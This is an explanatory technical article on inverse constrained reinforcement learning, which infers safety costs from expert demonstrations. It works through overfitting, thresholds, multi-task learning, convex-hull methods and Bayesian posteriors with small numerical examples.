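# Learning safety costs from demonstrations: overfitting, continuous states and random dynamics

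## What does it mean to learn a safety cost from demonstrations?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to avoid from agents that already avoid it. The input is a set of expert demonstrations, which are recordings of people or machines pursuing a goal while following rules that the program isn't given. The output is a cost function, which assigns high values to unsafe states and actions and values near zero to the rest. An engineer can then train a new agent to pursue the goal while keeping its cost low.

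Driving is the usual example. A car on a motorway has to keep a safe distance from the car in front, and drivers do this without a formula. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that people settle on a minimum gap based on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging, where the gap can shrink when the weather is fine and the traffic slow and dense, but has to grow when cars move fast on an emptier road in bad weather. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2025) notes that drivers also leave more room behind a truck. Writing all these rules by hand would be slow and would probably leave something out. Recordings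 of careful drivers already reflect them, but a program has to infer the rules from what the drivers do.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error, and its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s (for the car, its speed and the positions of the vehicles around it) and takes an action a, such as braking. A transition distribution p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. It depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A reward r(s, a) scores the step, such as by the progress the car makes.

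A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. The ordinary RL problem is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards, where the expectation averages over the randomness of both the policy and the environment.

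The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a), which is never negative, and a budget d, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, credit this model, the constrained Markov decision process, to work by Altman in 1999. The problem becomes:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

For the car, c could be 1 at every step on which the gap is too small and 0 otherwise.

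A budget of zero makes the constraint hard. Since costs cannot be negative, an expected total of zero means that no run with a nonzero probability can include a costly step. A budget above zero makes the constraint soft, so it only has to hold on average and individual runs can exceed the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a budget of 25 and a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. That might be tolerable for a rule about comfortable following distance, but not for a rule about hitting pedestrians.

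The distinction between hard and soft constraints is less clear when a neural network supplies the cost. Anwar and colleagues aim to learn hard constraints, but their network's output always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Every action therefore has a positive cost, and a budget of exactly zero would rule out every policy, so they use a very small budget instead.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

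Most RL algorithms maximise a single number and have no place for a side condition. The common way round this is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ ≥ 0 that turns the constraint into a penalty. Write J(π) for a policy's expected discounted reward and J_C(π) for its expected discounted cost. The problem then takes the form given in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

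max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive and the inner minimisation can lower the whole expression without limit by raising λ, so the outer maximisation never selects that policy. For a policy within its budget, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where only the reward remains. The best policy is therefore the same as before.

In practice, training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. While λ is fixed, λd is a constant, so improving the policy is ordinary RL with the reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a). The next step raises λ if the policy's cost exceeds the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under budget. λ is therefore the amount of reward deducted per unit of cost. If following closely gains a car 5 units of reward and incurs a cost of 1, tailgating still increases the net reward at λ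 = 2 but reduces it once λ exceeds 5.

The penalty weight λ responds only to the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* points out that two policies with the same mean cost change λ by the same amount, even if one has much higher costs in its bad episodes. Training may also fail to converge to the solution the theory predicts. Baert and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind are sensitive to the starting value of λ and to the learning rates, and do not guarantee that the trained policy will meet its constraints.

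### Working backwards from behaviour

All of this assumes that someone has written the cost down. The inverse problems start from behaviour and ask what the agent was optimising.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function. Many IRL methods describe each state and action by a short list of features φ(s, a), which for the car might be its speed, its lane and whether the gap is under 20 metres. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted sums of those features, E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]. The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging these sums over the recorded trajectories. If γ = 0.9, a policy that tailgates for only the first three steps of every run has an expectation of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for the "under 20 metres" feature, while a careful expert's is 0.

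If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, ω · φ, then a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same expected return whatever the weights are, so a learner can aim to match the expert's feature expectations without knowing the expert's weights.

ICRL infers a cost and usually takes the reward as given. Anwar and colleagues define the problem as finding a cost function under which the optimal policy would generate the expert's trajectories, given those trajectories, the decision process without its cost, and a budget. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) still assume a known reward and an unknown constraint in their main problem, and treat an unknown reward as a side case.

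The main reason for fixing the reward is that many pairs of reward and cost explain the same behaviour. A driver who stays 60 metres back may be obeying a rule about gaps, or may just be in no hurry. Liu and colleagues, in the benchmark paper, give this as the reason ICRL methods generally assume an observable reward. Even with the reward fixed, more than one cost function can fit. Fixing the reward is also convenient. Anwar and colleagues argue that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing those other things", and the first half is often easy to write as a simple reward. Whether the second half needs its own cost or could be included in a single learned reward is a separate dispute.

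Knowing the reward also lets the learner see where the expert gives up reward. In a cartoon from the same paper, two bridges lead towards a goal, and a lion occupies the lower bridge, which is on the shorter route. The learner trains in a simulator without the lion. The expert takes the longer route, which looks like a mistake under the stated reward, so a learner that knows the reward can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

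This conclusion depends on the expert being competent. Baert and colleagues assume near-optimal demonstrations and warn that poor ones could lead their method to assign a high cost to harmless regions.

### The loop on a small grid

Most ICRL methods alternate between training a policy, called the nominal policy, under the current cost and revising the cost by comparing that policy with the expert's behaviour. Liu and colleagues, in their survey, and Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, both illustrate this loop with a grid example that takes four rounds. We can build a version with numbers using the rewards from the gridworld in which Baert and colleagues test their method. Each step earns −1, except the step onto the goal, which earns +1. We leave out discounting to keep the sums simple.

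The grid has three columns and five rows. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell and the goal is the bottom-right cell. The expert knows that the three lowest cells of the middle column are dangerous, but the learner does not. The expert climbs the left column to the fourth row, crosses there, and comes down the right column.

| Row where the route crosses | Moves | Total reward | Penalty needed before the expert's route is better |
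|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 2 | 0 | more than 6 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | more than 4 |
| 3 | 6 | −4 | more than 2 |
| 4 (the expert's route) | 8 | −6 | – |
| 5 (top) | 10 | −8 | none |

In the first round the cost is zero everywhere, so the nominal policy goes straight along the bottom row. It scores 6 points more than the expert by passing through a cell the expert never enters. The method looks for this kind of evidence, and the learner raises the cost of that cell. Each cell has one feature, so feature expectations are expected numbers of visits, which here are one for the policy and none for the expert. After retraining, the policy crosses at the second row, again through a cell the expert avoids, and the learner raises the cost there. The same happens with the third row in the third round. In the fourth round the policy takes the expert's route, so no difference remains and the loop stops.

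Four rounds are enough if the learner bars each suspect cell outright, but finite penalties take longer here. If each correction adds a penalty of 3, the first lowers the bottom route's value to −3, and the policy moves up to the second row. The second correction lowers the second-row route's value to −5, so the policy returns to the bottom row, which is still worth −3. The expert's route becomes the best only after six corrections, when the penalties on the three cells are 9, 6 and 3. The learner therefore has to keep adjusting the penalties during training.

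The expert never enters the fifth row or the dangerous cells, so the demonstrations alone do not distinguish between them. The reward does, because crossing low would have earned more reward and crossing at the top would not. The nominal policy gains nothing by visiting the fifth row, so the cost there stays at zero.

The first policy in the loop is trained without a safety cost, so it enters dangerous states. Baert and colleagues accept that violations early in training are inevitable, which is one reason to run the loop in a simulator.

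### Checking the answer

On the grid, one can look up which cells are dangerous. For human drivers, nobody knows the true constraints, so there is nothing to compare a learned cost with. Liu and colleagues therefore add their own rule to the benchmark. They build a driving task from recordings of highway traffic, require a gap of at least 20 metres, and train an artificial expert with that rule. The learner receives only the expert's trajectories. An agent trained without the rule tends to break it for extra reward, while an agent trained with it gives up some reward to comply. The 20-metre figure is arbitrary, however. Baert and colleagues found that some scenarios begin with the added constraints already broken, so even the expert cannot bring its cost down to zero.

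Experiments usually report the reward together with the constraint violation rate. Baert and colleagues define this rate as the fraction of time steps at which a policy breaks the true, hidden constraint. The benchmark paper defines it as the probability that a policy violates a constraint in a trajectory. A car that breaks the constraint on one step of every 1,000-step run scores 0.1% by the first definition and 100% by the second, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

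### Three requirements

The grid is a forgiving place to learn a cost. It has fifteen cells, every move succeeds, and the one demonstration shows the best safe route. Roads offer none of these comforts. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Baert and colleagues presented their method as the first to handle continuous states and actions together with random dynamics. The later version, which Baert and colleagues published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025, sets out three requirements for an ICRL method:

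1. It should prevent overfitting to the expert data, which means learning a cost that penalises safe behaviour only because the demonstrations do not contain it. A car with such a cost might refuse to swerve into an empty lane to avoid a crash, because no expert in the recordings ever had to.
2. It should scale to environments with a continuous state space. Gaps and speeds vary smoothly, so a car will keep meeting dangerous situations that are on nobody's list.
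3. It should work under stochastic dynamics, where the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. Other drivers are unpredictable, and a method that confuses what the expert chose with what merely happened to the expert can put the cost on the wrong action.

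## Why does a learned cost overfit the demonstrations?

Demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour. Recordings of careful drivers, for example, never include a labelled mistake, so a learner has to infer every danger from what the drivers didn't do. Baert and colleagues divide the states that an expert never visits into those that a constraint forbids and those that offer too little reward to be worth visiting. A learner overfits when it treats the unrewarding states as forbidden.

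### Many costs explain the same behaviour

In the three-by-five grid of the previous section, the expert never enters the three dangerous cells or the three harmless cells in the fifth row. A cost on the three dangerous cells explains the expert's detour, but so does a cost on all six. An agent trained with either cost takes the expert's route, scores −6 and never enters a dangerous cell. The usual measures, reward and constraint violation rate, therefore do not reveal that the second cost wrongly penalizes the three harmless cells. The mistake appears only if someone inspects the cost itself or gives the agent a task that leads through the fifth row.

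A learned cost can always explain the demonstrations by forbidding everything they do not contain, which is known as the trivial solution. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call ICRL ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. They draw three forbidden regions that are all compatible with one recorded path, though only the region across the middle of the map had much influence on the expert's route. One remedy in the survey is to look for a minimal constraint set, the smallest set of forbidden state-action pairs that still accounts for the behaviour.

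Yue, Li and Liu (2024) formalise this preference in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They call a cost feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and they keep only the feasible costs that penalise as few state-action pairs as possible. Several costs can meet both conditions, so their method estimates the whole set instead of picking one.

Their conditions depend on an action's reward advantage, which is the reward an agent would gain or lose by taking that action once and then behaving like the expert. An action that the expert sometimes takes gets no extra cost. An action with a positive advantage that the expert never takes must cost more than the expert's behaviour. An action with a zero or negative advantage that the expert never takes is "non-critical", and its cost is zero under a hard constraint. Stepping up into the fifth row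 of the grid is non-critical.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) justify penalising positive advantages on the grounds that an expert that could have earned more through a permitted action would not have been optimal. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result in 2026 for short sequences of actions. Both results assume a flawless expert, but even then it is hard to classify actions that earn the same as the expert's. In an illustration, Yue and colleagues count an equally rewarding route that the expert never uses as a violation, but their formal conditions add cost only to actions that earn strictly more. The unused route might be dangerous, or the expert might just take the other one out of habit.

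### Forbidding too much and forbidding too little

A learned cost can forbid something safe (a false positive) or permit something dangerous (a false negative). If the experts obeyed the rules, the trivial solution has every possible false positive and no false negatives. A cost of zero everywhere permits everything, so it has every possible false negative and no false positives.

Demonstrations are much better at correcting false positives, where the learned cost marks a safe state as dangerous, than false negatives. One visit by a law-abiding expert is enough to show that a state is safe. The recordings offer at most indirect evidence that a state is dangerous, which is that no expert went there when some would have been expected to. To judge how strong that evidence is, a learner needs a model of how often experts would use each route if all routes were allowed.

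### The maximum entropy model

Most ICRL methods take this model from the principle of maximum entropy. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed it from work on reward learning by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. It describes an expert who prefers high rewards but does not always choose the best route. If actions have fixed outcomes, the probability of a trajectory τ is

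P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z if the constraints allow τ, and 0 otherwise

Here r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The partition function Z, the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all allowed trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. A weight can make the model expert more or less precise, but Scobee and Sastry treat it as part of the reward.

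The exponential comes from an optimisation problem. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the experts' average features, and the principle selects the one with the largest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which is the most random of them. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, write out the derivation. Let f(τ) be the trajectory's features, w the multipliers for matching their averages, and μ the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

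−log P(τ) − 1 + μ + w · f(τ) = 0

P(τ) is proportional to exp(w · f(τ)), where w · f(τ) serves as the reward. Every allowed trajectory has some chance of appearing, so a trajectory's absence from many demonstrations is evidence of a constraint.

Suppose three routes lead to a goal, with rewards of −2, −4 and −6, and the one recorded expert takes the −4 route. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.1353, 0.0183 and 0.0025.

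| Forbidden routes | Z | Probability of the expert's route | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1561 | 0.117 | – |
| −2 | 0.0208 | 0.881 | 2.02 |
| −2 and −6 | 0.0183 | 1 | 0.13 |

With nothing forbidden, the model gives the −2 route a probability of 87%, so the expert's choice of a different route is unlikely, and a constraint on the −2 route is a reasonable explanation. Once that route is forbidden, the model already gives an 88% probability that the expert will skip the −6 route, so one demonstration in which the expert skips it is little reason to call it dangerous. Forbidding the −6 route still raises the likelihood to 1, but this second constraint overfits the demonstration.

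The same thing happens with any number of demonstrations. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of their exponentials divided by Z to the power N. The demonstrations and the reward are given, so the learner can only change Z, and every further trajectory it forbids makes Z smaller. Scobee and Sastry point out that a learner with a free choice of constraints always maximises the likelihood by forbidding every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. Because this trivial solution is the exact optimum, a better optimiser would not avoid it.

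### The greedy method

Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to avoid overfitting. One is to restrict the learner to a library of plausible constraints, but someone has to know in advance what those constraints might look like. Another is to penalize larger constraint sets, but there are too many possible sets to check them all. A 9×9 grid has 2⁸¹ sets of forbidden cells, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. They choose the third way, which is to add constraints one at a time and stop early.

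Each piece is a minimal constraint that forbids a single state, a single action in every state, or a single feature, such as driving on a particular surface.

1. Start with nothing forbidden and compute the maximum entropy policy for the known reward.
2. Run that policy forward through the model to find the share of trajectories that contain each state, action or feature at least once. A trajectory that crosses a cell three times counts once, because forbidding the cell removes it only once.
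3. Strike out every candidate that occurs in any demonstration.
4. Select the remaining candidate with the largest share. This is the one whose removal shrinks Z most.
5. Measure how much the candidate improves the fit. If the gain is no larger than a chosen threshold, discard the candidate and stop. Otherwise forbid it and repeat the calculation with the trajectories that are left.

The method measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrated distribution of trajectories to the model's. This divergence falls by the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration, so in the three-route example the gains are again 2.02 and 0.13. With any threshold between these two numbers, the method forbids the −2 route and then stops. With a threshold of 0.1, it forbids both. Averaging over demonstrations matters because the total log-likelihood grows with the number of recordings. With twenty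 experts on the −4 route, the second gain would total 2.5 instead of 0.13, so a method that applied a fixed threshold to the total could forbid the −6 route even though it was no more suspicious than before.

For the five direct routes on the earlier grid, the gain is about 2.0 for each of the three dangerous cells and 0.13 for the crossing in the safe fifth row. The threshold can go anywhere in the wide gap between these values.

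Adding pieces one by one can miss a better combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i additions, the forbidden set covers at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i pieces would cover. This bound is 75% for two pieces and never falls below 63%.

### What the threshold controls

Suppose a candidate lies on trajectories with total probability p under the current model. Forbidding it multiplies Z by 1 − p, so the gain is −ln(1 − p), which does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The greedy method uses demonstrations only to rule out candidates.

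A threshold d therefore sets a minimum share of the expected traffic, p = 1 − exp(−d). If the model is otherwise right, the probability that none of N independent experts visits a safe state with exactly this share is (1 − p)ᴺ = exp(−dN), so we can also use d to work out how many demonstrations the method needs.

| Threshold | Share of trajectories a candidate needs | Chance that a safe state with this share goes unvisited: 1 demonstration | 20 demonstrations | 100 demonstrations |
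|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 95% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 90% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 2.0 | 86% | 14% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A high threshold protects safe states even when demonstrations are few, but it can also make the method miss real dangers. At a threshold of 2.0, the method ignores a danger unless 86% of the expected trajectories run into it. If the −6 route in the three-route example really had a hole in it, the recording would look the same and the gain would still be 0.13, so even a threshold of 0.5 would leave the hole out of the cost.

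Overfitting is worst when another route is worth as much as the expert's. If the −6 route were worth −4, like the expert's, forbidding it would bring a gain of 0.69 instead of 0.13, and a threshold of 0.5 would no longer prevent that. Only more recordings help. If ten experts chose at random between two equal routes, the chance of all ten picking a particular one would be about one in a thousand.

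Scobee and Sastry's experiments follow this pattern. Their simulated agent crosses a 9×9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving in eight directions and penalized for distance. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, every constraint the method found was real, but it missed some, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent whose goal lies to the right would hardly ever make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising.

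In results averaged over ten draws for each setting, lower thresholds led to more false constraints, and adding demonstrations reduced them. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fitted model matched the recordings closely, but a large share of its constraints were false.

In the second experiment, sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor, which Scobee and Sastry divided into one-foot squares. They had first learned a reward from walks through the empty room. The method found the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares, and it forbade three squares where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but might also have added more false squares. The missed squares were fairly harmless here, because the marked ones made a visit to any part of the obstacle unlikely.

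Because the method strikes out candidates, it can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, as Scobee and Sastry acknowledge. If one volunteer had stepped on the obstacle, the method could not have forbidden that square, even if the other fifteen had walked round it. More recordings reduce false positives, but they also make it more likely that one careless volunteer will cause the method to discard a true constraint.

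Methods that learn a neural cost do not choose from a list of candidates, so they need other ways to limit overfitting. Anwar and colleagues penalise costs that are not sparse, and Baert and colleagues describe their entropy weight β as a form of regularisation.

### Experts who want different things

The greedy method assumes that all the experts pursue one known reward, but some drivers want the fastest road and others a pleasant one. If the stated reward includes only speed, a fast road that the second group avoids will have fewer drivers than predicted, and the method may mistake their preference for a constraint. Shah and colleagues (2026) address this with Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), which infers both the experts' preferences and the constraints they share.

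MOCI must be given the number of expert types. It alternates between estimating the probability that each trajectory came from each type and updating the types' reward weights to fit their trajectories. It then searches greedily over the states that no expert visited. At each step it forbids the state whose removal most raises the likelihood of the whole mixture, and it stops when the gain per trajectory falls to the threshold.

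The test is a square grid with grass, rocks, water and ordinary tiles. Agents start in the top-left corner, finish in the bottom-right and cannot enter water. Ten trajectories come from an expert who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks, and Shah and colleagues shuffle the twenty without labels. On a 6×6 grid, MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several safe tiles that neither expert had visited, including an ordinary tile towards the top right.

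The layout makes this mistake likely. Experts can move only up, down, left and right, so every tile, ignoring the water, lies on some shortest route between opposite corners, and distance alone gives them no reason to avoid any tile. When terrain preferences keep both experts off a safe tile, that tile will look dangerous unless the model gets those preferences right.

Shah and colleagues measured the false positive rate on a 5×5 grid at thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2.0. The rate was highest with a single demonstration, then fell and levelled off as they added more. The threshold of 2.0 gave the lowest rate. Enlarging the grid to 10×10 while keeping 20 demonstrations raised the rate slightly, because the demonstrations covered a smaller part of the grid. These results agree with the earlier arithmetic. However, a learner that forbids nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so the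 low rate at 2.0 is not a reason to choose that threshold.

Papers also define the false positive rate differently. For Scobee and Sastry, it is the share of the learned constraints that are false. Shah and colleagues report a rate of about 2% over 50 runs at a threshold of 0.05, but their precision of 0.87 means that about 13% of the tiles MOCI forbade were safe. Their 2% must therefore be the share of safe tiles that MOCI forbade. MOCI also found 95.5% of the water in those runs, so both errors were small.

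The paper's main comparison is on a 5×5 grid and uses the mean squared error between the true and learned constraints. MOCI scored 0.027, against 0.25 for the greedy maximum likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' neural method. If a constraint is simply 1 or 0 on each tile, one wrong tile out of 25 adds 0.04. MOCI was then wrong about less than one tile per run on average, and the greedy method about six. (The neural method's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so its score does not convert into a number of tiles.)

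A gap of five or six tiles is probably too large to be luck, even on so small a grid, but its cause is less clear. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with only one type of expert, so it had to explain both the grass-lover and the rock-lover with a single set of preferences. The error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, and the standard deviations, 0.038 and 0.032, were larger than the errors. Adding the second type improved the likelihood by a small, statistically significant amount, but any effect on the constraints was almost too small for a test of this size to detect. The one-type version still learns its reward from the demonstrations, while the older greedy method is given the reward, so MOCI's advantage over that method may come mostly from fitting the reward and much less from telling the experts apart.

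## How can more varied data or an account of uncertainty reduce overfitting?

Twenty recordings of the same commute contain little information about streets off that route. The threshold in Scobee and Sastry's greedy method keeps a learner from calling those streets dangerous on little evidence, but it also keeps the learner from detecting any real danger there. A learner can do better if some of the recordings cover those streets, or if it tracks how uncertain its conclusions about them are.

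### One constraint across several tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks that have different rewards but share a constraint, so demonstrations of one task can correct mistakes the learner makes on another. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

For a single task, they set up a game between two players. The policy player looks for the policy with the highest reward whose cost, under the current constraint, is no greater than the expert's. The constraint player then picks the cost function that best separates all the policies so far from the expert:

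maximise over c: Σⱼ [J_c(πⱼ) − J_c(π_E)] − R(c)

J_c(π) is a policy's expected total cost under the candidate constraint c, π_E is the expert's policy, and R(c) is a penalty that keeps the choice of c from changing sharply between rounds. Kim and colleagues prove that, even if the expert is not optimal, at least one constraint produced during these rounds leads to a policy that earns at least the expert's reward. That policy also violates the true constraint no more than the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks with more rounds.

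However, this guarantee covers only the demonstrated task, and even the trivial solution of forbidding every state the expert never entered can satisfy it. In practice the game tends towards that solution because training usually rewards some randomness in the policy. The policy therefore occasionally enters every reachable state, and the constraint player gains by forbidding those that the expert never entered.

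The three-by-five grid shows how a second task helps. If the policy enters the middle cell of the harmless fifth row in 5% of runs and the expert never does in the first task, a cost of 1 on that cell adds 0.05 to the constraint player's score. The second task runs from the top-left corner to the top-right. The expert walks straight across in two moves, for a reward of 0, while a policy trained with the false cost makes a four-move detour through the fourth row and scores −2. The expert enters the middle cell once and this policy never does, so the false cost now changes the combined score by 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, and the constraint player does better without it. The costs on the three dangerous cells remain because no expert enters them in either task.

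The second task has to take the expert along a different route. A return trip from the bottom-right corner to the bottom-left passes through the same nine cells as before, so it doesn't show that any other cells are safe. Varied tasks can also reveal dangers that a single task would not. For example, a goal to the upper left would probably have exposed the diagonal ban that Scobee and Sastry's learner missed.

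The multi-task algorithm trains one policy per task and updates a single cost from the combined data. It also discards in advance any candidate cost under which some expert exceeds a budget of zero. If costs cannot be negative, any cell that an expert visits even once must therefore have zero cost.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. The ant can pass through the walls, but each step inside one has a cost of 1. The ten tasks lead from the left side of the maze to cells in the right-hand column. Counting the cells in the published maps gives these errors:

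| Source of the learned constraint | Wall cells found (of 36) | Free cells wrongly marked (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 |
| Ten separate networks, average output | 36 | 16 |
| Ten separate networks, highest output | 36 | 33 |
| All ten tasks together | 36 | 0 |

With one task, the false walls cover seven of the ten cells in the goal column. Combining ten separately trained networks doesn't help, because a cell that one expert crosses may be missing from the other nine networks' data. Joint training uses that one crossing for every task.

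The perfect score comes from one maze and one threshold for classifying a cell as a wall, and the learned cost depends only on the ant's position. Restricting the cost's inputs this way prevents much overfitting by itself. On an easier problem, where the cost could depend only on the ant's velocity, Kim and colleagues recovered the true speed limit of 0.75 from a single task.

The approach needs a known reward for each task and has to solve one constrained RL problem per task in every round. It also needs enough tasks. According to the theory, identifying an arbitrary constraint exactly takes as many independent, optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which would be 60 for our grid with four moves per cell. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding and offer a weaker guarantee that holds on average over new tasks from the same source. With 1,000 candidate constraints, an error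 of 0.1 in the cost per step and 95% confidence, the bound in their proof is about 2,100 tasks. Ten were enough in the maze, so the bound is probably very loose, and it can't be used to predict how many tasks a real kitchen would need. Baert and colleagues object that the strategy depends more heavily on diverse demonstrations, and that some environments may not offer several tasks.

### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

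*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that learns constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. The drivers may have different, unknown destinations and tastes, as long as they all drive safely. CoCoRL permits only policies whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the drivers'. These averages form the convex hull of the demonstrations, the region a rubber band stretched around them would enclose.

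Suppose two features count the seconds a driver spends tailgating and speeding. One safe driver averages 4 seconds of tailgating and no speeding, which gives feature expectations of (4, 0), and another has (0, 6). If the unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, a policy with feature expectations of (2, 3) has an expected cost halfway between the two drivers' costs. Neither driver exceeds the budget, so this policy cannot exceed it either. The same holds for any number of unknown constraints of this form. This guarantee covers only expected costs, so individual runs can still exceed the budget of a soft constraint.

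The hull rightly excludes a driver at (4, 6), since a rule that limits the total to 6 seconds would allow both demonstrators but not this driver. It also excludes a driver at (0, 0), who never tailgates or speeds, because CoCoRL doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer.

Baert and colleagues call the vulnerability of such methods to overfitting a major drawback. CoCoRL does overfit by their definition, since it excludes safe behaviour only because nobody demonstrated it. But Lindner and colleagues prove that no set that extends beyond the hull is safe in every case. For any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrators behave optimally and that policy is unsafe. A learner that knows the reward can infer that the expert stayed out of the fifth row of our grid because it wasn't worth visiting. Without the reward, the learner can't tell whether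 that was the reason or whether the row is unsafe, so it has to stay out too if it must guarantee safety.

Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to combinations of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. The concern is plausible because, if the new reward is also a weighted sum of the features, it is highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. The learner then does no better than copying the most suitable expert. In 10×10 gridworlds with unchanged dynamics, CoCoRL scored the same as an idealised imitator that chose the best demonstration for each new reward. Both stayed safe, while the methods based on IRL all broke the constraints.

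CoCoRL did better in driving tests than this argument would lead us to expect. Lindner and colleagues used a simulated four-way intersection and, in one test, learned from left and right turns but rewarded the car for going straight. CoCoRL stayed safe and did much better than imitation, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car used a default controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward.

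More demonstrations enlarge the hull, and Lindner and colleagues prove that the lost reward eventually falls to zero if the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards are varied enough. This can be slow in the worst case. If the true safe set has 100 corners, the bound requires about 15,200 demonstrations to reduce the chance of losing any reward to 5%. The safety guarantee requires that every demonstration is safe and that the features capture whatever makes driving unsafe. One reckless driver in the data would extend the hull to include reckless behaviour.

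### Keeping several explanations

A learner can also estimate how probable each possible set of constraints is, instead of choosing one. Bayesian methods start with a prior probability for each set, multiply it by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that set, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior. Scobee and Sastry point out that with a uniform prior the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so their maximum likelihood answer is also the most probable one. The greedy method reports only a single set, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

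We can calculate the posterior for the three routes from the previous section, with rewards of −2, −4 and −6. The recorded expert takes the −4 route, which leaves four possible constraint sets, each with a prior probability of 25%.

| Forbidden routes | Likelihood of one demonstration | Posterior after one | Posterior after twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.117 | 5.5% | under 0.1% |
| −2 | 0.881 | 41.6% | 7.3% |
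| −6 | 0.119 | 5.6% | under 0.1% |
| −2 and −6 | 1 | 47.2% | 92.7% |

After one demonstration, the most probable explanation is still that both routes are forbidden. But adding up the rows gives an 89% probability that the −2 route is forbidden and only 53% that the −6 route is. The −6 route started at 50%, and its probability barely changed because the expert's choice revealed almost nothing about that slow route.

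With twenty experts on the −4 route, the probability that the −6 route is forbidden rises to 93%. That figure depends on the maximum entropy model, in which about 12% of experts would take the slow route if it were allowed. Real commuters may never choose the slow route, even if it is allowed. The posterior measures uncertainty about the constraints but not about the model of the expert, so if that model is wrong, more data can make the learner confident in the wrong constraints.

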